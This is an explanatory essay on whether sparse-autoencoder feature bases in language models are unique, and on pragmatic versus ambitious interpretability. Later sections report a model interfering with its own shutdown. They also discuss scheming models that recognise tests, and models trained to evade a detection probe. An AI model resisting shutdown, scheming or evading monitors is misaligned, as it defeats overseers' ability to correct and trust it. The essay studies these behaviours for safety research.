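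A developer could also remove the residual by replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ at one layer for every token. All later layers would then receive only sums of listed latents, so the list would be complete at that layer. The model would be less accurate, because it would lose any information in the residual. The developer would still have to understand the latents and what later layers can compute from their combinations.

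## What would make a feature basis unique, and would uniqueness be enough?

A feature basis can be unique if the ways its features combine are restricted enough, but accurate reconstruction alone never makes it unique. The main theorem for sparse dictionaries requires exact reconstruction and far more varied data than a language model can supply. Uniqueness would not be enough for safety, because a method can return the same basis every time even if none of its features match a meaningful concept.

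### Why fitting the data leaves the basis open

Since a decoder can undo any reversible remixing of the latents, one might try to rule out the remixed versions by requiring the latents to be statistically independent, meaning that the strength of one says nothing about the strengths of the others. Independent component analysis (ICA) takes this approach. Its linear form assumes that

$$x = As$$

where $s$ is a list of independent sources and $A$ is a matrix that mixes them. Engineers use it to separate signals that several sensors have recorded as mixtures.

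Independence does not determine the sources uniquely if they have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Points drawn from two independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. If $R$ is a rotation, then $x = As = (AR^{-1})(Rs)$, and the rotated sources $Rs$ are just as independent as the originals. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its means and covariances, and two mixed signals have only two variances and one covariance, which are too few to determine the four unknown entries of $A$.

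Other distributions break the symmetry. If the points fill a square evenly, rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond, where a large first coordinate forces the second to be small. The rotated coordinates are no longer independent, which distinguishes them from the originals. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the sources are then fixed up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift. His strongest version allows for Gaussian noise, as long as no source has a Gaussian part. But it also requires that there be no more sources than dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

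If the mixing can be nonlinear, even non-Gaussian sources do not guarantee a unique solution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted. For example, stirring a disc in the middle of the evenly filled square, so that the inner points turn further than the outer ones, leaves the square evenly filled. The new coordinates are therefore independent, although inside the disc each one depends on both of the old ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that a standard construction produces independent components even from sources that were not independent, so finding such components is not evidence that the data came from them.

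Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) extended this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose each coordinate of a representation matches one independent factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. They proved that another set of factors would generate exactly the same data, with every factor in one set depending on every factor in the other. A method that uses only the data can't match both sets. Finding the true factors requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

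They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. Random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out good models without labels. Better-separated factors also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, much as SAE latents brought little benefit to probes.

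None of this proves that SAEs must fail, because the theorem allows any nonlinear relationship between factors and data, whereas an SAE assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Strong assumptions of this kind can restore uniqueness. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, uniqueness in the nonlinear case can come from structure over time or from an additional observed variable that changes how the sources are distributed. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that suitable restrictions on the mixing process can be enough without such a variable.

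### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that the dictionary $D$ is known, and we only need to find which of its columns produced an activation $x$. Whether the answer is unique depends on the spark of $D$, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). If a code $z$ with $Dz = x$ has fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero entries, every other code that produces $x$ has more nonzero entries than $z$.

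If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$. The difference $z - z'$ has fewer than $\text{spark}(D)$ nonzero entries. If it were not zero, the columns of $D$ matching those entries would form a dependent set smaller than the spark, which is impossible, so $z = z'$.

The taste directions from the salted caramel example make a small case. Let

$$s = (1, 0), \quad t = (0, 1), \quad c = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1)$$

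stand for sweetness, saltiness and salted caramel. No two of them are parallel, but all three lie in a plane and are therefore dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes are guaranteed to be unique only if they have fewer than 1.5 nonzero entries, which means one. With two, the guarantee fails:

$$(3, 1) = 3s + t = 2s + \sqrt 2\, c$$

A very sweet and slightly salty food has the same activation as a sweet food combined with salted caramel. Both codes for that activation have two active entries and no negative strengths, so an SAE's usual restrictions don't exclude either.

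In a space of 768 dimensions, any 769 directions are dependent, so the spark is at most 769 and the guarantee covers at most 384 active entries. Randomly chosen directions almost always reach this limit, and SAEs typically use far fewer than 384 entries at once. Learned dictionaries can have a much lower spark. If a dictionary contains directions for mathematics and algebra as well as an exact blend of the two, its spark is 3, however many other entries it has.

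### When the dictionary itself is fixed

Researchers who train an SAE know neither the codes nor the dictionary. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) gave conditions under which the data determine both. Suppose each activation is $x = Az$, where $A$ has $m$ columns, any $2k$ of them are linearly independent (a spark above $2k$), and $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. They proved that, with enough suitably varied examples, any other dictionary of $m$ entries that reconstructs the data exactly with at most $k$ active per example has the same entries as $A$, apart from order and scale. The proof does not assume that the other dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

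The case $k = 1$ shows why. Each activation is a multiple of one entry in $A$ and of one entry in the rival dictionary $B$. No two entries of $A$ are parallel, so two of them can't be multiples of the same entry of $B$. One example for each entry of $A$ is therefore enough to pair off all the entries of the two dictionaries.

For larger $k$, the examples have to cover every combination of entries. In one version of the theorem, it is enough to have $k + 1$ random examples for each set of $k$ entries, or

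$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

in total. A dictionary with 16 entries, three of them active at a time, needs $4 \times 560 = 2{,}240$ examples. With 16,384 entries and 64 active, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the formula gives about $10^{182}$. The number is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that in experiments with moderate compression, fewer examples seem to be enough.

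The requirement for varied combinations has a real purpose, which the coloured shapes can illustrate. The nine objects never combine two colours or two shapes. Take any vector $v$, add it to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions. Every object keeps its activation, because

$$(c_{\text{blue}} + v) + (s_{\text{square}} - v) = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$$

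If $v$ is half the circle direction, the new "blue" entry points partly towards circles, but the six new entries reconstruct all nine objects exactly with two active at a time. More varied data would rule out this alternative, because an object with twice as much colour, $2c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$, needs three of the new entries instead of two.

With nine entries and one active, by contrast, the $k = 1$ argument fixes the nine combined latents up to order and scale. The theorem can therefore make the compound dictionary unique, even though colours and shapes are the simpler units. It gives uniqueness relative to a chosen $m$ and $k$, but doesn't determine which values are right.

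| Condition | Why it is doubtful for language models |
|---|---|
| Each activation is a sum of at most $k$ fixed directions | Some features may be curved or need several dimensions, and the number present probably varies |
| The dictionary reconstructs activations exactly | Current SAEs leave a substantial residual |
| Any $2k$ entries of the true dictionary are independent | A model may represent a combination as well as its parts |
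| The examples cover enough combinations | Many concepts rarely or never occur together in text |
| The rival dictionary has the same size and sparsity | Nobody knows the true number of features |

Hillar and Sommer proved their theorems only for exact data, although they expected versions for noisy data to hold. They also did not show that training will find a dictionary that meets the theorems' conditions, so two SAEs can end up with different latents even if a unique best solution exists.

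### Using pairs of inputs

Pairs of inputs can supply some of the missing evidence. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues describe as an example of a method with a uniqueness guarantee, use pairs that differ in an unknown but small number of concepts. For instance, two reviews might describe the same film, one favourably and the other not. If $x = Az$ for the first and $x' = Az'$ for the second, then

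$$x' - x = A(z' - z)$$

Whatever the two reviews have in common cancels out in $z' - z$, so only a few of its entries are nonzero. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the differences between activations instead of whole activations. This doesn't require labels for which concepts changed, whereas computing steering vectors from contrasting prompts requires a known contrast.

Coloured shapes show what a pair adds. Changing a blue square into a red one shifts the activation by

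$$(c_{\text{red}} + v) - (c_{\text{blue}} + v) = c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}}$$

so the arbitrary vector $v$ disappears. The shift is the same in every version of the six-entry dictionary.

The method is guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary across the pairs, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, it can't separate them. A developer could collect pairs in which one changes and the other doesn't, but would first have to suspect that the two are confused. The method also misses any concept that never changes within a pair, because that concept doesn't affect the differences. It is therefore better suited to identifying concepts a developer can vary than to listing everything a model represents.

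### Making consistency a goal

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure differences between training runs and choose training methods that reduce them. If latents recur across runs, researchers can reuse their labels and check one another's findings, instead of interpreting each new dictionary from scratch.

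Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $m$ entries each, it matches every entry $a_i$ in the first with a different entry $a'_{\pi(i)}$ in the second, choosing the matching $\pi$ that gives the highest average similarity:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lvert a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}\rvert}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

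The result is 1 if the dictionaries differ only in the order, scale and sign of their entries.

Song and colleagues base their optimism on Hillar and Sommer's theorem. TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents by design, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. In an artificial setting with 16 true directions, three active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the older ReLU design. Song and colleagues used 50,000 examples, well above the 2,240 in the formula, and set the SAE to the correct size and sparsity.

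A dictionary of the wrong size reduced consistency between runs more than it reduced accuracy. With 80 true directions and 160 latents, each true direction had a good match in the dictionary (0.95 on average), but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents could learn many different directions. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the average match was 0.75 and the PW-MCC was 0.60.

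On activations from Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues' best TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is not directly comparable to the 42% of shared latents that Paulo and Belrose found in the same model, because PW-MCC averages over all pairs, including poor ones, and ignores the encoder. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and for each design they reported the training settings with the highest PW-MCC. About 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

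The low-similarity pairs differed in meaning as well as direction. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of the two latents in each pair matched, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with similarities above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent designs in this study, but ReLU SAEs were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2. One likely reason for the difference is that the ReLU SAEs on Pythia had more rarely active latents. Nobody can yet recommend one design as the most consistent in general.

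Rare latents are the main weakness:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which ten groups of 80 features occurred at different rates, the most common group ten times as often as the rarest. A dictionary with only 80 latents gave each group a share roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. At that rate, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two, so different runs can easily learn different features from the rare groups. A high average PW-MCC is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary will reliably find a dangerous concept that rarely appears.

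Some critics regard SAE latents as merely useful descriptions and see no reason to expect the same ones each time. Song and colleagues reply that useful descriptions are more useful if they are stable, and that safety claims in particular need a stated and tested level of stability. Their argument is persuasive for any claim about a particular latent, but it matters less for a probe whose scores are the same in every adequate dictionary.

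### Decomposing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights instead of its activations, might seem to avoid these problems. For a single weight matrix $W$, the simplest form is

$$W = \sum_{i} u_i v_i^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Each component measures the activation along a direction $v_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. The components can sum exactly to the weights, leaving no residual.

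Requiring the components to sum exactly to $W$ still doesn't make them unique. For example, a matrix that copies two coordinates unchanged can be split into a component that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, or into components along any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane. In general, if the $u_i$ and $v_i$ form the columns of $U$ and $V$, then $W = UV^{\mathsf{T}} = (UM)(M^{-1}V^{\mathsf{T}})$ for every invertible $M$, which is the remixing problem again.

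A further condition is needed, such as that the model can do without most components on any given input. If the model uses the first coordinate on some inputs and the second on others, this condition favours the original axes over the rotated ones. But the result then depends on which inputs one tries, so one has to test whether separate runs agree, as with SAEs. The method's developers have so far reported results only for fairly small models.

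### A unique basis that means little

Principal component analysis (PCA) usually gives a unique basis. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found. If the variances along these directions all differ, the directions are unique up to sign. Together they span the whole space, so no information is lost. PCA therefore meets two of the three requirements for a canonical basis, uniqueness and completeness, if completeness means only that one can rebuild every activation.

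But the components need not match concepts. Suppose that a model represents "French" and "legal" by directions $p$ and $q$ of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Let their strengths vary independently across texts, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix is $C = pp^{\mathsf{T}} + qq^{\mathsf{T}}$, and

$$C(p+q) = 1.6\,(p+q), \qquad C(p-q) = 0.4\,(p-q)$$

The principal components therefore point along $p + q$ and $p - q$. The first is high for texts that are French, legal or both. The second is high for French texts that aren't legal and low for legal texts that aren't French. Neither is a detector for French or for legal text. PCA could not have found $p$ and $q$, because its components are always at right angles and $p$ and $q$ are not.

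Separate runs can agree completely even when every direction they find is wrong. For example, two runs of PCA on the same data would have a perfect PW-MCC of 1, but the components score only 0.67 when the same formula compares them with the true directions.

In this example, ICA would recover $p$ and $q$ from enough data if the strengths were not Gaussian. Pajunen and Karhunen write in *Self-Organizing Maps for Independent Component Analysis* that ICA often gives a "clearly more meaningful" representation than PCA. Both methods return a unique answer under their own conditions, so uniqueness can't settle which one to use. That choice depends on whether independence or maximum variance better describes how the concepts behave.

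### What else a safety user would want

Zhang and Wang (2026) set out a fuller list of requirements in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They call the goal a basis of *atomic interpretable units*, in which people can trace a model's output to units that make sense to them. Uniqueness is not one of their five criteria. The last column applies the criteria to the principal components above:

| Criterion | What it requires | Do the principal components meet it? |
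|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two units stand for the same concept | Yes, going by their directions |
| Completeness | The units cover every concept | Yes, going by reconstruction |
| Monosemanticity | Each unit stands for one concept | No |
| No dead units | Every unit is used | Yes |
| Per-input sparsity | Few units are active on any one input | No, both are normally active |

With hundreds of components, almost all would be active on every input, and few would have a clear meaning. These two failures matter most to a person reading an explanation.

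SAEs do better on sparsity, but Zhang and Wang found weaknesses in the latents that matter most. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total latent activation that a latent contributes. A language model read a description of each latent and tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activate it. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the others. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, so the descriptions were informative for both groups. The gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, but ideally the descriptions would work better for the dominant latents.

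In the median SAE, the most dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent, counting pairs whose decoder directions have a similarity above 0.7. In some of these pairs, the two latents write a similar direction but respond to different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. For example, one latent in an SAE for Pythia-160M responded to "the", while another responded to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations on a set of test prompts made the model more likely to continue with "aim".

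Sharding could mislead a safety user even if every training run produced the same shards. A monitor that watches one shard misses the concept in contexts where only the other is active, and switching off one shard leaves the other working. Shards with exactly parallel directions would also violate the spark condition, because parallel directions are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorem would not apply.

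Zhang and Wang define the five criteria relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, which the user has to choose because the model doesn't determine it. Someone who counts mathematics as one concept needs one latent for it, while someone who distinguishes algebra from geometry needs at least two. Each could have a dictionary that meets all five criteria for their own purpose, but the two dictionaries would differ.

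Zhang and Wang also describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use. A latent can have one clear meaning and no duplicates yet not affect the behaviour in question, because later layers may not use it in that context.

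## Do results from a non-unique dictionary hold beyond the cases tested?

Results from a non-unique dictionary can hold in new situations, but passing a set of tests does not guarantee that they will. Two explanations of what happens inside a model may agree on every test and then disagree in deployment. Some researchers think well-chosen tests on practical tasks are the best available response. Others think safety eventually requires a much fuller understanding of the model.

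### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he thought the most ambitious version of that hope was probably dead. He saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI.

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had changed direction, towards research it can check on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. For example, researchers who want to detect a future model's hidden goals might practise on a current model that colleagues have trained to have one.

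The change came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve their reconstruction and sparsity, but learned little about whether they were useful, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, where plain probes did better than SAEs. It also concluded that the field's useful results, including the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had come from a very incomplete understanding of the models. The team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers may be able to ignore or contain.

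On this approach, a dictionary is one tool among many, and researchers should try simpler ones first. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes a case where researchers needed no dictionary. A model had to solve some maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when the prompt asked it not to. Its written reasoning suggested that it did this because it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation.

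The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt. When told that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the model stopped resisting. It also complied when told that it would be deleted and replaced after the task, which is hard to reconcile with self-preservation. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even when told that shutdown takes priority. The explanation therefore held for new prompts but may not hold for other models.

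### The identifiability objection

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only under a certain condition. It has to rule out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Let $E$ be the set of explanations that fit the proxy results, and let $G(e)$ be 1 if the method would achieve the real goal under explanation $e$, and 0 otherwise. The wider conclusion is justified if

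$$G(e) = 1 \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

This is a demand for identifiability, applied to explanations instead of dictionaries.

The interview with Wiblin contains a good example. The researchers who developed ROME edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed what the model knew. But Nanda points out that an edit could produce the same answers without replacing the old fact, by adding a new one so strongly that it drowns out the old one. A further question separates the two possibilities:

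| Question | If the edit replaced the old fact | If the edit drowned it out | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| How do I get to it? | Directions to Rome | Directions to Rome | Directions to Rome |
| I love the Eiffel Tower. Where was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu | Possibly Rome | Rome |

As with unlearning, the difference matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights.

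Joshi and colleagues give other examples of results that did not generalise, including edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and SAE probes that perform poorly on new kinds of data. In their view, the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

That can't be the whole explanation for the SAE probes' failures. The same training data didn't fully determine the weights of plain probes either, yet plain logistic regression usually did better than the SAE probes on the changed data in the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict such failures.

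### Does the objection require a canonical basis?

The objection requires only that $G$ be the same across the remaining explanations, which may differ in every other way. This is a much weaker requirement than a canonical basis. In the Eiffel Tower example, one more question was enough to count against one explanation, without anyone having to list the model's features.

A canonical basis would not always be sufficient, either. Suppose it contains one feature for harmful intent, $h$, and another for mentions of weapons, $m$, each either 0 or 1. If $h$ and $m$ are equal in every training example, three different probes fit the labels perfectly:

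| Probe | Harmful request about weapons | Ordinary request | History question about medieval weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $m$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(h + m)/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two columns of scores come from cases that resemble the training data, and they don't favour one probe over another, so the developer needs labelled examples like the history question to choose between them. A canonical basis could help by showing that $h$ and $m$ are separate features, which would suggest what examples to collect. But another dictionary with latents for both could do the same, and a developer could also think of the problem without a dictionary.

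If deployment resembles the tests, the developer may not need to know which explanation is right. Suppose a monitor makes no errors on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the traffic it will handle. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, whatever the monitor has learned to detect. This bound no longer applies if the traffic changes or attackers start searching for mistakes, and the sample may miss very rare failures. Joshi and colleagues' objection matters most in these cases, though they accept that extensive testing deals with part of the problem.

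They suggest strengthening a claim about a steering vector by checking whether the vector works on other kinds of input, affects only the intended concept, and has effects that combine sensibly with the rest of the model's computation. These checks are also compatible with pragmatic research. Nanda's team likewise recommends looking for ways a method could do well on a proxy but fail at the real goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". This detector could score very well on a benchmark and miss every carefully planned deception.

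### The case for fuller understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. His main concern is how long a safety method will keep working. If developers do not know why a method works, he writes, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working." He argues that a method they understand is more likely to work on future models, or that they will at least get some warning before it fails.

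Gao also argues that understanding helps most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation. His example is scheming, where a model behaves well only to get a chance to pursue other goals. More varied tests may not help if the model recognises all of them as tests. This is a stronger argument against relying on proxy tasks than the Eiffel Tower example, where the model had no apparent reason to hide anything and one more question was informative.

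Even so, the measures of progress that Gao proposes don't require a canonical basis:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the model. Good explanations should leave its performance unchanged.
- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour by replacing activations that, according to their explanation, shouldn't matter.

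Two different dictionaries could both pass the feature-quality test, because it requires a readable description that leaves out little of importance, which is closer to completeness than to uniqueness. Current methods are far from this goal. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

Gao is nevertheless encouraged by how much simpler circuits have become. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models it trains from scratch to be easier to interpret. He expects researchers could extend the techniques to existing models,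 but that remains to be shown.

Christopher Potts of Stanford offers a more general defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and he says AI researchers "should be as ambitious as biologists." Nanda also compares interpretability to biology in the interview with Wiblin, but his point is that biologists have achieved a great deal without a complete account of any organism, and researchers may be able to do the same with neural networks.

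One response to Gao argues that full understanding is impossible because no person can keep all the details of a large model in mind. Studying one question at a time does not solve this, because to be certain of the answer, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it. Similarly, showing that a model has no harmful features requires a complete list of its features. If ambitious researchers settle for good but imperfect evidence, it is unclear how their approach differs from the pragmatic one.

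Another response to Gao agrees with him, arguing that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than ambitious ones. If developers use a probe to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until the probe stops detecting it, the model may learn to evade the probe instead of behaving better. A deeper understanding might let them find and correct the cause. This is a reason to continue ambitious research, but not evidence that it will succeed in time.

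### Can researchers pursue a metric and understanding together?

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving a chosen metric. Pragmatic interpretability tries to do both, but the post predicts that researchers will end up prioritizing the metric. Methods based on studying a model's internals take extra work to develop, yet they have to compete with simpler methods that don't. Researchers may then continue the work that scores best, even if other work would teach them more about the model.

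The post uses the example of NLAs, which describe activations in words, much as activation oracles do. It objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. An NLA could therefore score well on a task without giving a reliable account of the model.

This is a plausible concern about incentives, but the post does not measure how often it happens. Researchers on a pragmatic project can also test their understanding directly by making a prediction that would probably fail if their explanation were wrong, as in the shutdown experiments. Nanda's team accepts that open-ended research might produce the most important discoveries and thinks some of the field should pursue it.

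Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, see less conflict between the two aims. They would judge interpretability by whether it leads to decisions and improvements outside the field. In their view, practical success is also evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than just the analysis. To count as a success, they say, a method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and seeds, and avoid damaging the model's other abilities. They point out that many studies lack such comparisons and do not test whether their results carry over to other models, datasets and tasks.

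### How well do random dictionaries score?

High scores can also mislead if a dictionary could earn them without learning much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had partly random components. They used three kinds of restriction:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction is random and never changes, but the encoder can still learn when the latent should be active.
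- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can change during training, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder.** The pattern each latent responds to is random and fixed. Training can change only its activation threshold and its direction in the decoder.

The SAEs were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens. In one test, a probe was trained on the one or five latents that best separated two classes of text. In another, one fact about a subject was changed to see whether other facts stayed the same. For example, an edit might move Paris to Japan while leaving French as the language spoken in Paris.

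The table shows average results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
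| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of latents were also almost as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90), compared with 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests does not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The evidence supports this conclusion, but "random" SAEs did not fully match trained ones. No single restricted SAE in the table does well on every test. The soft-frozen SAE is the best of these at editing and the frozen decoder is the best at probing, and the summary comparison uses whichever is best for each test. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probes and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the differences that were not significant may still be real.

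The editing scores are also less impressive than they look, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, and such an edit would fail completely on the first and succeed on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to that baseline. On a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

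The soft-frozen SAEs can also learn more than their name suggests. Let $w_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of a real feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $w_0$, as the rule requires. Its similarity to $f$ is now 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn to detect $f$ without any restriction.

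In a stricter version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, but the encoder was still free to learn. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and single-latent accuracy only to 0.637. Freezing the encoder harmed the descriptions much more, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A good description thus seems to depend more on what a latent responds to than on the exact direction it writes.

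If a developer only needs edits that score about 0.72, the soft-frozen SAE is adequate, even though its directions stay close to random ones. But a researcher can't use the same score to argue that the latents are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Checks across dictionaries and situations

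Researchers can test separately whether a result depends on the dictionary and whether it depends on the inputs:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other seeds | A result that depends on one training run | A gap that all runs share | Li, for switching off latents |
| Change the dictionary's size | A result that depends on the level of detail | A gap at every size tested | Kantamneni and colleagues, for probes |
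| Compare with partly random SAEs | A good score that requires little learning | Failures on new inputs | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Use new kinds of input | A result that depends on the original test data | Situations nobody thought of | Smith and colleagues, for harmful prompts |
| Find cases where explanations disagree | A wrong explanation | Explanations nobody thought of | Nanda's team, for shutdown resistance |

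Repeating an analysis with different seeds is especially useful because SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can differ greatly in usefulness. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the fully trained SAEs explained almost the same share of variance with every seed (standard deviation 0.001), but the standard deviation was 0.026 for single-latent accuracy and 0.049 for editing. A developer who got an editing score of 0.75 from one SAE could easily get 0.70 from another trained with a different seed. The general finding that such edits work to some extent would still hold, but a claim that one design beats another by 0.03 would need more runs.

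Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the three restricted versions, use several seeds where possible, and report the difference on each test separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so five seeds would take about 60 GPU-hours. That is manageable for a model of this size, but a frontier model would need far more GPU time.

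Dictionaries trained from different seeds may all miss the same features, so a result that holds across them still needs testing on new inputs. A developer can repeat the whole analysis with each dictionary and test every version on those inputs. If all versions lead to the same safety decision and it proves correct, the developer has good evidence that the decision doesn't depend on a particular dictionary, at least for inputs of that kind.

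This combined test would be most informative for audits, where dictionaries have a clearer advantage than in monitoring. Researchers could train SAEs with several seeds and sizes on the open version of the auditing game, give each one to the same AI agent, and compare how often the agent finds the hidden objective. They could then repeat the comparison on models with other objectives. Large differences between SAEs of the same size would show that the choice of seed affects the audit, even if every discovery is easy to confirm afterwards.
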